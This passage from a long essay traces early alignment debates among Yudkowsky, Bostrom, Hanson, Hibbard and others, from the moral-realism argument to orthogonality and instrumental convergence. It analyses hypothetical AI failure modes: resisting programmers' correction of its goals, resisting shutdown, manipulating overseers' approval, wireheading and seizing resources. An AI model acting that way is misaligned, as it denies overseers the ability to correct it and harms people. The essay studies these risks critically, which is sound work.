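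When asked what would happen if people got it wrong, he answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought the risk of Yudkowsky's endless torment was slim, and that safeguards could reduce it further. For example, the moral system might include a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule its other laws by democratic decision. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, simply because people want to survive. The universe had enough resources for a superintelligence to be generous. He also called this a "moral insurance policy", in case human life turned out to have great moral value after all.

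Bostrom made the stronger argument in this exchange, though his proposal had gaps. He relied on the AI's understanding to address the worry about rigid definitions, but this works only if the AI wants to follow the intended meaning, and he didn't explain how to make it want to. The democratic clause has a similar problem, since a superintelligence that wanted a particular result might be able to persuade voters to choose it.

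However, Yudkowsky's question applies equally to his own plan. Somebody has to write the instruction to seek correct moral answers and decide what counts as one. If that person gets it wrong, the error may grow in the same way as an error in a hand-written list of values.

### How confident Yudkowsky was

Yudkowsky was less sure than his reply to Bostrom suggests. On 25 March 1999, in the thread where he argued with den Otter, he wrote that neither he nor another subscriber, Lee Daniel Crocker, would do anything irrevocable without first becoming superintelligent, and that by then they would have arrived at the same truth whatever ideas they had started with. But he also mentioned the possibility that late-stage Powers are "sensitive to the initial conditions", in which case the starting ideas would matter.

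Later that day Yudkowsky said that whether the Powers would treat people well was a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He still favoured building a superintelligence, because he thought this route was about ten times as likely to end happily as all the others combined. As an illustration, if people had a 20% chance of surviving long enough to build one, the coin flip would give a 10% chance of a happy ending, and all other routes together would add about 1%.

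His doubt was partly about what morality requires. Elsewhere in that message he imagined Powers keeping a "suboptimal humanity" alive only because killing everyone might scare other species away from their own Singularity. Since that reason has nothing to do with the people themselves, a superintelligence could be perfectly moral, as he understood the word, and still destroy humanity.

### The premises one by one

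Anyone who wants to rely on this argument for safety needs four premises:

- Realism: there are moral truths that don't depend on what anybody happens to want.
- Discovery: a superintelligence would find them.
- Motivation: it would act on them once it had found them.
- Content: those truths favour the survival and welfare of people.

Philosophers have argued longest about moral realism, the view that moral truths exist, but the expected-value argument makes it less important than it looks. Yudkowsky only needed to show that the possibility of there being no moral truths gave no reason to prefer one choice over another.

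Discovery is harder to assess. Intelligence helps in physics partly because wrong theories make predictions that fail. It is less clear what would fail if a mind held a wrong moral theory, so two superintelligences with different starting assumptions might each develop a consistent morality and never agree. Bostrom avoided most of this difficulty because he needed the superintelligence only to learn what people mean by "good" and "right", and what people say and do provides plenty of evidence for that.

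Bostrom denied the motivation premise. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must feel at least some pull towards doing it. But a slight pull is not enough for safety, because other desires may outweigh it, as they often do in people, and it is doubtful that a machine would feel even that. A chess program could predict perfectly how much each move would upset its opponent and still choose whichever move was most likely to win. Better predictions of the opponent's feelings would not make the program kinder, because they would affect its play only if they helped it win.

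The content premise, that morality favours human interests, gets the least attention in the exchange, although Yudkowsky doubted it. People who expect a moral superintelligence to be safe usually assume it. Bostrom was willing to favour human survival even if morality did not, so he needed neither this premise nor the one about motivation.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to 2000 in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that some people, probably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He saw that these people would have a reason to oppose his project and support another that took their preferences into account, even if nothing is right and respecting those preferences therefore isn't right either.

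This undermines the calculation, because it means plans can differ in value to people even if nothing has objective value, so the constant c no longer drops out. Suppose plan A is to build any superintelligence as fast as possible, and plan B is to take longer and give it a fallback morality. If superintelligences follow an objective morality, A is better by 1 unit because it leaves less time for a nanotechnological war. If they don't, B is better by 10 units because people survive. With these invented numbers, A is better only if the chance that superintelligences follow an objective morality is above 10/11, or about 91%.

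Yudkowsky at first thought of the fallback as a small repair, but it forced him to think technically about how to put a morality into an AI. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how slowly the rest of his view changed. In 2001 Friendly AI was still a contingency plan for what he called the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. Having a plan for that case let him admit a 10% chance, and later a 20% chance, that he had been wrong. He dropped his 1999 idea of a large open-source project, but he still meant to start writing code as soon as the institute had the money.

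He finally gave up the belief in late 2002, according to his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. While working on a science-fiction story, he had imagined a physical effect that allowed only certain futures to happen, with no mind behind it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that this gave him a third example, alongside human intelligence and natural selection, of an optimization process, meaning a process that pushes the future into a small part of the range of possible outcomes. An AI of this kind has a model that predicts the outcome of each action and a utility function that scores the outcomes. If its builders put in a different function, the same machinery will steer towards a different future. A moral truth can change what the AI does only if the function gives it weight.

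He then reexamined his 1997 design and decided that it would certainly have wiped out humanity. As far as it was coherent enough to judge, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He does not explain why, but the reason is probably that an AI still searching for its goal will keep collecting things that are useful for any goal, and will never stop if the search never ends. He decided that he was not ready to write code and had to stop.

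In these posts he gave two reasons for having missed the problem for so long. He had treated "should" as something that compels any mind that works it out, and had assumed without noticing that this was what people mean by "right". He had also refused to define intelligence because he had seen others define it badly, and he writes in *My Best and Worst Mistake* that this refusal allowed sloppy reasoning. Without a definition, he could easily count moral insight as part of intelligence and then conclude that intelligence brings moral insight.

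Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 posts as a confession that he hoped readers would learn from, and he admits he is unsure of the order and even the years of some events. The posts may also make his younger self look more confident than he was. In one, he says he had assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the coin flip of 1999. But a message he sent to SL4 on 29 December 2004 confirms the main point. In it he wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", and blamed an overreaction to his parents and others, who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He still thought they were wrong about humans, but in arguing against them he had extended the link to AIs, where it did not hold. By then he accepted the default reading, and when another subscriber wondered what AI was likely to do,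 he answered that it would turn the solar system into paperclips.

### Later defences of the link

The idea that reason leads to morality is much older than the mailing lists. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational agent acts only on principles that it could want everyone to follow, and that wrongdoing is therefore a failure of reason. Chalmers considers what this would mean for AI in the same paper where he quotes Good on the intelligence explosion. If intelligence goes with rationality, and rationality goes with morality, then an intelligence explosion should bring a morality explosion. This is the best philosophical case for the view because it supports the premise about motivation, which Yudkowsky had simply assumed.

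The traditional reply comes from David Hume, who held that reason tells us how to get what we want but not what to want. A narrower reply doesn't depend on whether Hume or Kant was right. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, and designing better machines does not obviously require rationality in Kant's sense. Even if Kant was right about fully rational beings, engineers might build something that was not fully rational in his sense but was brilliant at designing machines and persuading people, and it would still be dangerous.

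Readers of *My Childhood Death Spiral* argued about the link between intelligence and morality with a more everyday example, the killing of cows for meat. One, TGGP, imagined a cow thinking that superintelligence must imply supermorality just as the slaughterman's bolt entered its brain. Another answered that people kill cows only because they are not yet clever enough to make steak without them, and would ban the killing once they could. This is reasonable, since more capable minds can often get what they want with less harm to others, and Bostrom had made much the same point about generosity to humans. But even if sparing the cow takes little effort, somebody has to care about it a little to make that effort. Someone also pointed out that people who no longer needed cattle would probably keep fewer of them, and would go on building over animals' habitats.

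One argument in the same discussion was that evil tends to be self-destructive. Psychopaths often harm their own futures as well as other people, and a future self is to some extent a different person. A mind that plans ahead therefore already cares about somebody other than its present self, and may find it hard to justify stopping there. The argument may well hold for creatures that begin by caring about themselves. But an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can plan for centuries without caring about anyone, because it would protect its future self in order to make more paperclips.

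The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has objected to the practical form of the orthogonality thesis because, he argues, anyone who accepts it can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make people more moral. Education does seem to improve many people, but its students are human beings who already have some sympathy for others and usually want their approval. They show how learning affects minds that start out this way, and a new kind of mind may start out very differently.

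Even if Kant's view is right, timing is a problem. A seed AI is not superintelligent when its builders switch it on, so it has to choose its first changes to itself before it has the wisdom that is supposed to make it good. It will judge those changes by whatever standard its builders gave it. If that standard is bad, the AI may become powerful enough to do great harm before it is wise enough to see why it shouldn't.

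## The view that an AI's aims are a separate design choice

Several subscribers held that an AI's aims are up to whoever designs it. On this view, intelligence affects how well an AI pursues its aims but has little effect on what they are, so being powerful or clever does not by itself make an AI either dangerous or safe. The builders still have to describe the aim correctly and make sure it survives in a mind that can rewrite itself.

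### Why a self-rewriting AI might keep its goal

In January 1997 Bostrom asked what could motivate a superintelligence that he called "autopotent", meaning that it has complete power over itself and a good general understanding of how it works. It might rewire itself with a robot arm, or just rewrite its own program. He thought superintelligences would tend to be autopotent, because self-knowledge would come easily to them, and they would get power over themselves either from people or by their own cunning.

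Suppose the builders motivate such a system with pleasure. They ask it to solve a hard physics problem, and it expects pleasure as a reward if it succeeds. But if it ultimately wants the reward, it can get the pleasure much faster by turning it on directly, at full strength and for as long as it likes. It could even put itself into exactly the state it would have been in after solving the problem. It would then have no interest in physics or any other task.

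Bostrom's solution was to give the system an external goal, so that its final goal is for the problem to be solved. Neither switching on its own pleasure nor tricking itself into believing it had succeeded would solve the problem. The system would predict this, so it would do neither.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system has a 60% chance of solving the problem and that success brings it one unit of pleasure. If its goal is pleasure, working yields 0.6 units on average, while rewiring itself might yield a million. If its goal is to solve the problem, working gives a 60% chance of success and rewiring gives none. Two systems with these different goals will choose differently even if they are equally intelligent and make identical predictions.

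This is a good argument that a goal can be stable, but it works for bad goals too. An AI that wanted only paperclips would refuse to rewire itself to feel content, and it would refuse to become kinder for the same reason. Bostrom also assumed that builders can make an AI care about the solution itself. A program has only its sensors and memory to go by, so its builders have to design it to treat them as evidence about the problem rather than as the thing it wants.

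Bostrom was suspicious of the popular idea that superintelligences would naturally devote themselves to intellectual or spiritual pursuits. He reasoned that a mind that can attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to a useful one. He gave the popular idea as one example of the general mistake of assuming that laws of human psychology will apply to other minds.

He also expected desires about desires to become very important, because once technology lets agents choose what to want, their first-order desires will depend on what they want to want. He therefore thought that long-term predictions would depend mainly on the limits of physics and the higher-order desires of whoever has the most power when that technology arrives. If he was right, the people who set a powerful AI's first goals may be making a choice that nobody can revise.

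### Hanson's two predictors

Hanson defended a similar separation in July 1998, in reply to a subscriber called Dan C., who thought people might be unable to understand a superintelligence's motives, let alone predict them. Dan had listed some possible motives and the actions that would follow. For example, a superintelligence that wanted to maximise its long-term power would send self-copying probes in all directions, and one that wanted to die would shut itself down. Dan asked how anyone could assign probabilities to such a list.

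Hanson asked why Dan linked intelligence and motives so closely. He thought that intelligence "doesn't change one's primary purposes much at all", though it may change people's tactics as they learn which actions have which consequences. To predict the motives of future beings, he proposed looking at two things:

- Selection, meaning the motives that tend to spread in a given situation.
- Legacy, meaning the motives that descendants keep from their ancestors and adapt to new circumstances.

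A wish to colonise space scores well on both criteria, while a wish to die scores badly, except in odd cases where an old motive changes its meaning in a new setting. Hanson therefore thought people could say something about Dan's list without being superintelligent themselves.

He allowed that intelligence might affect motives in two ways. Clever creatures can foresee what selection will favour, and those that want to be selected can change in advance, which speeds up the process. They may also try to bring their assorted inherited preferences under simpler principles.

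Legacy is a poor guide to an AI that somebody writes from scratch, which has no ancestors and gets whatever its builders put in, on purpose or by accident. Legacy is a better guide to uploads, which would start with human motives. Hanson's remark about simpler principles is also more worrying than he made it sound. People value many things that do not follow from any one principle, and a mind that simplified these values might discard some that matter a great deal.

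### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

A subscriber posting as Zero Powers wrote on the Extropians list in September 2000 that he or she could see why people would want a friendly AI, but not why the AI would want to be friendly. Zero Powers thought a superior mind would probably feel exploited if people asked it to work on their "puny, little problems" when it could be exploring the universe.

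Yudkowsky replied on 5 September that Zero Powers had described how they themselves would feel, rather than how an AI would. He argued that humans have mental machinery for resenting exploitation because they evolved in groups where it helped to favour oneself and notice cheats. An AI would have no such machinery unless somebody built it. He added that if all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do".

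The point about resentment is strong, but the last remark doesn't follow. An AI with no supergoal has no reason to do anything, including obey. It will grant requests only if its builders have made granting them one of its goals, or a means to one.

Zero Powers then argued that a mind content to grant wishes would have no curiosity, and that nobody could build a superintelligence without curiosity because its builders would have to force-feed it all its knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could seek knowledge as a subgoal, to grant wishes better, without needing to feel pleasure each time it saw a new solar system. He thought goals and the ability to model reality were enough for a mind.

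Zero Powers next worried that everything might change when the AI became sentient. It might ask whether it was fair for ignorant humans to give it orders, or read Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, and start considering its own interests. Another subscriber, who signed as xgl, replied that self-interest is an evolved adaptation too, and that a superintelligence might have no special attachment to itself. But xgl was less confident than Yudkowsky. Humans are the only sentient beings we know well, xgl wrote, and a mind without self-interest or emotion is so far from human intuition that "perhaps all bets _are_ off", though not in the way people expect.

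Zero Powers also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency. Yudkowsky kept saying that nobody could predict an unevolved mind from human psychology, yet he seemed to expect an AI to be friendly to people who were friendly to it. Friendship and returning favours are also evolved human habits. Zero Powers doubted that anyone could teach an AI about friendship without also teaching it about enmity, or about returning favours without giving it the idea of cheating.

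Yudkowsky said that he expected no such exchange of favours. He favoured treating the AI as a friend because friendly programmers would tell it the truth and help it understand, which he thought was the only way to build a coherent mind. This removes the inconsistency. It also means that programmers would have to design the AI to be kind, because treating it kindly would not be enough.

The thread ended with the question of whether friendliness was a supergoal and, if so, what would keep a sentient AI committed to it. Yudkowsky wrote that if there is no objective morality, questions about the meaning of existence have no answers, but an AI would lack the machinery to suffer over this. In that case, he thought, it should keep its original goals until it found something better. If there is an objective morality, he wrote, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway."

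Zero Powers objected to this second case that if the AI might throw out its original goals, there could be little assurance that it would stay friendly. The criticism was fair, because in 2000 Yudkowsky still thought that morality might bind any mind that understood it, and he could not hold that belief and also promise that an AI would keep the aims its programmers gave it.

Zero Powers was less convincing about what the AI would do next. The argument that an AI that asked "What is the best course of endeavor for me" would conclude that obeying humans was not the answer assumes the AI would judge by its own interests, which was the point in dispute. A better objection is that Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing a mind from scratch. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up human resentments along with human knowledge, even if nobody intended it to.

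### From an argument to a design

In June 2001, Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length attempt to turn these answers into an engineering plan. It ruled out designs that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such designs would fail once the AI outgrew these limits. He also told designers to assume that the AI would improve itself in weeks or hours and have its own nanotechnology. He compared this to designing a bridge for tanks, because minivans can cross it too, whereas a bridge designed for minivans is unsafe for tanks.

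In the plan, a subgoal loses value when the AI becomes less sure that it will serve a supergoal. In one example, the desirability is 23.75 if the AI takes action A and 8.94 if it doesn't, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. If event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If circumstances change and A is worth only 10.06, E's value automatically drops to 8.35, but the supergoals stay the same.

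Yudkowsky used this to answer an argument he said he kept hearing. Someone would point out that retaliation, for example, is sometimes useful, and conclude that an AI would eventually give itself an instinct for it. He replied that an AI could retaliate as a subgoal, only when it helped. An instinct would also make it retaliate when doing so caused harm, and an AI that cared about people would not accept that harm for a tiny gain in speed.

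#### A mind with no self at the centre

The plan depends most on the AI having no goals centred on itself. Yudkowsky imagined pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to see what was behind it. He thought it would react in much the same way to a question about its own welfare. It would care about the people nearby but not about itself.

Yudkowsky argued that evolution added selfishness to minds, and that builders of an AI could leave it out without having to suppress anything. Many people assume that any mind able to think about itself will value itself. But if self-concern came from this kind of self-reference, he reasoned, a goal system would value the goal system. Human goals instead protect the whole person, which is what we should expect if natural selection put them there, since the whole person reproduces.

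This is a good answer to Zero Powers's worry about resentment, but an unselfish AI might still resist being switched off, because staying on helps with nearly any task.

Yudkowsky also returned to wireheading, the problem of an AI that rewards itself. Some critics held that any mind would come to value its own signal of success above success itself, and might convert solar systems into storage for an ever larger score. Yudkowsky objected that if signals always replace what they stand for, the AI should next replace the score with a mere belief that the score is high. His main reply, close to Bostrom's, was that an AI chooses between futures by its present goals, so it would see a future self full of meaningless pleasure as a bad outcome.

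#### Goals the AI might have wrong

An AI that judges the future by its present goals will also protect any mistakes in them. Suppose an AI is certain of three supergoals, and its programmers decide that one was an error. The AI will stop them from removing it, because it can then expect to achieve all three goals, whereas its future self would otherwise pursue only two.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoals in the way that it is uncertain about facts. He compared three ways in which an AI might understand the task of being Friendly:

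- It tries to achieve whatever its concept of Friendliness contains. It can succeed by changing the concept to contain something easy.
- It tries to achieve a fixed description, such as fulfilling people's requests and not violating their wishes. It has no reason to change the description, but it will also defend it against programmers who have found a mistake.
- It tries to achieve something in the outside world that the description only approximates. It gains nothing by changing the description, and it welcomes better information about what the description should be.

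He wanted an AI of the last kind, and called the arrangement "external reference semantics". The AI treats what its programmers tell it as evidence. In his example, it starts out 90% sure that some action X is Friendly. If X is Friendly, the programmers will say so 80% of the time and almost never object. If X is not Friendly, they will object 90% of the time, wrongly approve 1% of the time and otherwise say nothing. Out of 100,000 cases, they would approve X in 72,000 where it is Friendly and 100 where it is not. Approval therefore raises the AI's confidence that X is Friendly to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86%. An objection makes it 99.90% sure that X is unfriendly. Silence raises its confidence that X is Friendly slightly, to about 95%, because the programmers are more likely to speak up if X is unfriendly.

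These figures hold only while what the programmers say depends on whether X is Friendly. If the AI could make them approve of anything, approval would be equally likely either way, and hearing it would leave the AI's confidence at 90%. An AI that wanted to know whether X was Friendly would therefore not manipulate the programmers, but one that wanted their approval would.

Yudkowsky saw this danger and warned that attaching probabilities to goals was not enough. If some signal can adjust the probabilities, a badly built AI will treat the signal as its real goal. He also admitted that the plan involved some circular reasoning, since the AI trusts its programmers partly because they told it they were reliable, but he didn't think this flaw was fatal.

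### The dispute with Hibbard

Hibbard agreed that builders can choose an AI's aims. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had written that greater intelligence will always find a way round measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard (2006), in *two questions for Ray Kurzweil*, asked him whether people could avoid this by designing AI that values human happiness rather than its own freedom. Such an AI would have no motive to get round the measures. Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to give an AI such a value.

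Hibbard published his proposal in a computer graphics journal in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they had learned permanently into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. These machines would learn by reinforcement, becoming more likely to repeat actions that made people happy and less likely to repeat those that made people unhappy. They would also learn to predict future happiness and act on the predictions.

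Yudkowsky attacked the idea on SL4 for several years. In December 2002 Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky took him for a behaviourist in B. F. Skinner's tradition because Yudkowsky was ignoring credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions earned a later reward. A system that solves this problem can plan a long way ahead. In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy a test based on faces, voices and body language. He predicted that the AI would seem to work well until it could replace people with mannequins, or until it calculated that it could win the resulting fight.

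In June 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people can, and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a person. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the example contradictory because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

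#### Knowing and wanting

Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard was measuring stupidity by how far the result was from what Hibbard wanted. He wrote that "the AI *is* the code," so it does not look the code over and return it to the programmers if the code does the wrong thing.

The underlying dispute was over whether more capability repairs a badly specified aim. An AI of Hibbard's original kind has a model of the world and a built-in scoring rule. Greater intelligence improves the model but not the rule. The AI may therefore recognize that a molecular picture is not a happy person and may still prefer the picture if the rule gives it any credit.

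A human body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms. If a molecular smiley-face takes 10,000 atoms, the matter in one body would make about 7 × 10^23 of them. Even if the rule gave each smiley-face only a billionth of the credit it gives a smiling person, their total score would be about 7 × 10^14 times the person's. More intelligence would make this worse, because the AI would find more efficient ways to make the smiley-faces.

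Hibbard could reply that a well-trained rule would give the pictures no credit. Yudkowsky's answer was that training could not cover this case, because a young AI cannot make molecular faces and so is never corrected for making them. Many rules would give the same results on every example the trainers show it but different results on the faces. Once the AI could make them, he argued, the number of faces would outweigh the trainers' "frantic frowns".

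#### Hibbard's stronger version

Hibbard had by then given up the idea of permanently building in the recognition of people and their happiness. In a 2004 paper he had proposed two learning processes that run together. One keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with its judgements. The other learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as recognised by the first. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise this version and to say whether reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or could produce an intelligent AI that was still unfriendly.

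He also set out the conditions for a fair test. The superintelligence

- recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as people change
- counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people
- combines everyone's happiness in a way that gives no reward for simply changing the number of people, for instance by averaging
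- gives unhappiness more weight than happiness
- models what makes each person happy in the long term
- models how people affect one another's happiness.

Most of these safeguards depend on the first one. Suppose the AI kills all 6.5 billion people alive in 2006 and builds 10^20 blissful mannequins that its rule counts as people. If each dead person scores −1 and each mannequin +1, the mannequins outnumber the dead so heavily that the average is within about one ten-billionth of the maximum. Giving unhappiness ten times the weight would not change this much. The AI would gain nothing from the scheme if its rule never counted a mannequin as a person.

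Hibbard's later design is better than his first because it tries to make the AI's best understanding of who is human also control its reward. But if the recognition process once admits something that is not a person, that thing will help decide what counts as a person afterwards. The AI might also find it easier to influence people's agreement than to earn it. The design in *Creating Friendly AI* has the same weakness, since it works only if the AI wants the truth behind its programmers' approval more than the approval itself.

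Yudkowsky was right on the narrow point that greater capability helps an AI learn what people meant, but this knowledge changes its conduct only if its aim already refers to what they meant. Bostrom's 1998 proposal had depended on the same condition. Hibbard was right that one example cannot prove that every reinforcement learner must fail, and that Yudkowsky had chosen a version Hibbard no longer defended. Yudkowsky was too quick to say he could see no relevant difference between the two versions. He offered to add a footnote with Hibbard's reply, but in his later essay *Magical Categories* he still used the smiley-faces and Hibbard's answer to them, and complained of an "indignant reply".

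Yudkowsky was at least as hard on his own work, telling Hibbard that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and that it too was "a legitimate example of what not to do". By 2006, each man had withdrawn his own 2001 design, though both still believed a good design was possible.

### Separable in principle, but not with present methods

Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 9 January 2026 he discussed its argument online with three other veterans of the Extropians list: Max More, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who places himself firmly in the pro-AI camp, compares the event to a revival festival because the same people were discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s.

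More asked whether the disaster Yudkowsky expects is specific to today's language models and training methods. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky answered that any black-box method would lead to much the same problems. A black box here is a system whose makers cannot inspect its workings well enough to see why it does what it does. He had originally imagined Friendly AI as a clean design that people would build from scratch and understand, but the field went straight to black-box methods. He said that people would need a "very white box" and extremely different technology before he would even reconsider the odds, and he was no longer sure this would be enough, given how people had handled the technology so far.

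For black-box methods, this is the strong reading, that no work can prevent the harm. For AI in general, it is closer to the default reading, because he still leaves some room for a different technology. His reasons resemble his objection to Hibbard. Trainers can reward a young AI for saying the right things, but he does not think they can learn from this whether it will still be on their side when it is vastly more intelligent than they are. He compared studying how present systems work to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

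He had more hope for people who improve their own intelligence. A hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads might alter one of their number, watch the result and proceed in small steps. He argued that many humans start out friendly, and that it is easier to check whether a change has made a human smarter than to check an AI's real aims. Hanson's idea of legacy supports this, but the uploads would still have to rule out the possibility den Otter feared, that even a benevolent person might turn genocidal.

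#### The replies

More did not see why several AIs with different starting points and different training would all turn against people. He expected them to make trade-offs or to settle for results that were good enough. Yudkowsky replied to the idea that many goals would make an AI safer by saying that a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, are no better for you than one. His example was Bill Gates, who wants many different things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. This is a good answer about trade-offs, because they help people only if at least one of the objectives takes people into account. It does not address an AI that stops when it has enough, which might leave most of the world alone.

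More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. Even if he is right, Yudkowsky's argument would apply to any other black-box system that did. More's other main point was that delay is harmful, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI might prevent it. That is a reason to accept some risk, but it has no bearing on whether builders can control an AI's aims.

Sandberg thought that messy systems with unclear, changeable objectives were closer to human brains. Nobody could prove such systems safe, but several imperfect layers of protection might make them safe enough. He conceded that the layers would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them. He pointed out that natural selection, which favours only reproductive success, "totally lost control" of humans, and that the result was much richer than anything it selected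 for. Humans might lose control of AI in a similar way and be succeeded by something valuable. But the comparison supports Yudkowsky's main point, because natural selection rewarded one thing and produced minds that want others. Whether people would like what succeeded them is a separate question, and Yudkowsky was unwilling to bet that they would.

Vita-More argued for what she called bilateral alignment, in which people and machines each give some weight to the other's preferences. The web page of her Human+ AI Project objects that the paperclip and black-box comparisons assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback, oversight and adaptive design that shape real systems. Both *Creating Friendly AI* and Hibbard's 2004 proposal relied on feedback too, but it corrects an AI's aims only if the AI treats it as information about what people want. If the AI is only trying to score well, the same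 feedback may teach it to please its supervisors. More himself complained at the event that AI systems had become increasingly flattering.

Mindplex's writer made a different objection, that any sufficiently complex system is partly a black box, including other people. This is true, but people can live together without reading one another's minds partly because they share a biology and a long history, which gives them a lot to go on when they guess about a stranger. As Yudkowsky told Zero Powers in 2000, nobody can assume that an AI shares that common ground.

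These replies are all consistent with the idea that intelligence and aims can vary independently. Ben Goertzel, the developer of Webmind, comes closest to rejecting that idea. In an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a series of debates on AI risk, he called the orthogonality thesis "a very dishonest and misleading idea". Shapira records in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that Goertzel thinks a superintelligence may well converge on compassionate values even if it "starts off kind of nasty". Goertzel added that he had tried to convince himself of this but had not quite managed it yet.

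## The view that indifference joined to power is enough

From 2000 onwards, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others argued that an AI could be dangerous even if its builders meant no harm. It might kill people while pursuing an aim that has nothing to do with them, so an aim that merely leaves people out could be as deadly as a hostile one. They therefore thought it far too hopeful to expect an AI to be safe just because builders choose its aims and hardly any would choose one that is bad for people.

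### From spare parts to paperclips

The idea came up in the Extropians thread where Zero Powers had asked why an AI would want to be friendly. Another subscriber, Jon Reeves, thought it made more sense to ask why an AI would want to be unfriendly. He asked what motive it could have, since killing or enslaving several billion people would take even a superintelligence a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky (2000) answered "None" on 7 September in *Why would AI want to be friendly?* The worry was that a superintelligence would see no particular difference between people and other matter, and "will use us for spare parts."

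Reeves also expected a superintelligence to value diversity, as he thought most intelligent beings do. Yudkowsky replied that Reeves could only mean most humans, and that many humans don't value it either. He asked how such a goal would get into an arbitrary piece of source code. The goal of being friendly to people was simple to explain, because the programming team would put it there.

This answer was incomplete, because an AI has no use for spare parts unless it is making something. Only two days earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence that granted people's requests for lack of anything better to do, and that AI would not take anybody apart. To show that indifference is dangerous, he also needed a reason to think that most goals require a great deal of material.

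People are also a poor source of material. Six billion people weighing 50 kilograms each have a total mass of 3 × 10^11 kilograms, about one twenty-trillionth of the Earth's mass. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) gave a better account of the conflict: people need scarce resources to live, and AIs may have other uses for those resources. They thought this danger likelier than a rebellion by machines that come to resent their low status, which they dismissed as science fiction. If superintelligent AIs took all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own projects, people would probably die even if no machine touched them. Leitl had feared much the same outcome, but his argument relied on selection among competing AIs, whereas this one needs only a single AI with a single goal.

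The best-known example of such a goal is making paperclips, which Bostrom used twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). To show that an artificial mind need not have human motives, he first imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system, and the AI turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

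Bostrom didn't explain what sort of mistake would produce this goal. He offered paperclips only as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, though the example can make the whole worry look silly. He also described a subtler failure, in which the AI creates a world that people today would think desirable but that has permanently lost something essential to a good life.

### Why different goals call for the same means

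In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) tried to show that the paperclip-making AI was not a special case. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His opening example was a chess-playing robot, which he thought would be dangerous unless its builders designed it very carefully.

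Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, took up the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people fill in a tax return every year because it keeps them out of trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He preferred to talk about instrumental reasons. His instrumental convergence thesis rests on five such reasons, each with exceptions:

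| What the agent would seek | Why it helps with most goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| To survive | It can do more for its goal if it is still there | Software with exact copies need not protect any one of them |
| To keep its final goal | A future self with another goal would stop pursuing this one | Partners may trust it only if it adopts a goal they can check, such as keeping its promises |
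| To think better | It makes fewer mistakes | Good advice is available, or the extra thinking costs more than it gains |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials and energy | The technology costs more to develop than it would ever return |
| More resources | It can build, compute and defend more | It lacks the technology to use them, or rivals already hold them |

The exceptions matter most for AIs of moderate ability. An AI that must share the world with people and other AIs may do better by trading than by seizing things. Bostrom's case is strongest for what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He admitted that nobody fully understood how the possibility of other superintelligences would change the reasoning. Several researchers later looked for mathematical proofs that most goals favour seeking power, and critics dispute how much those proofs establish.

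### The argument and its debts

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Almost any goal can accompany high intelligence.
2. Most goals make resources and survival useful.
3. Few goals protect people.
4. A powerful enough agent will get what it pursues.

So a powerful enough AI will probably take or destroy what people need to live, unless somebody has made sure its goal is one of the few that protect them.

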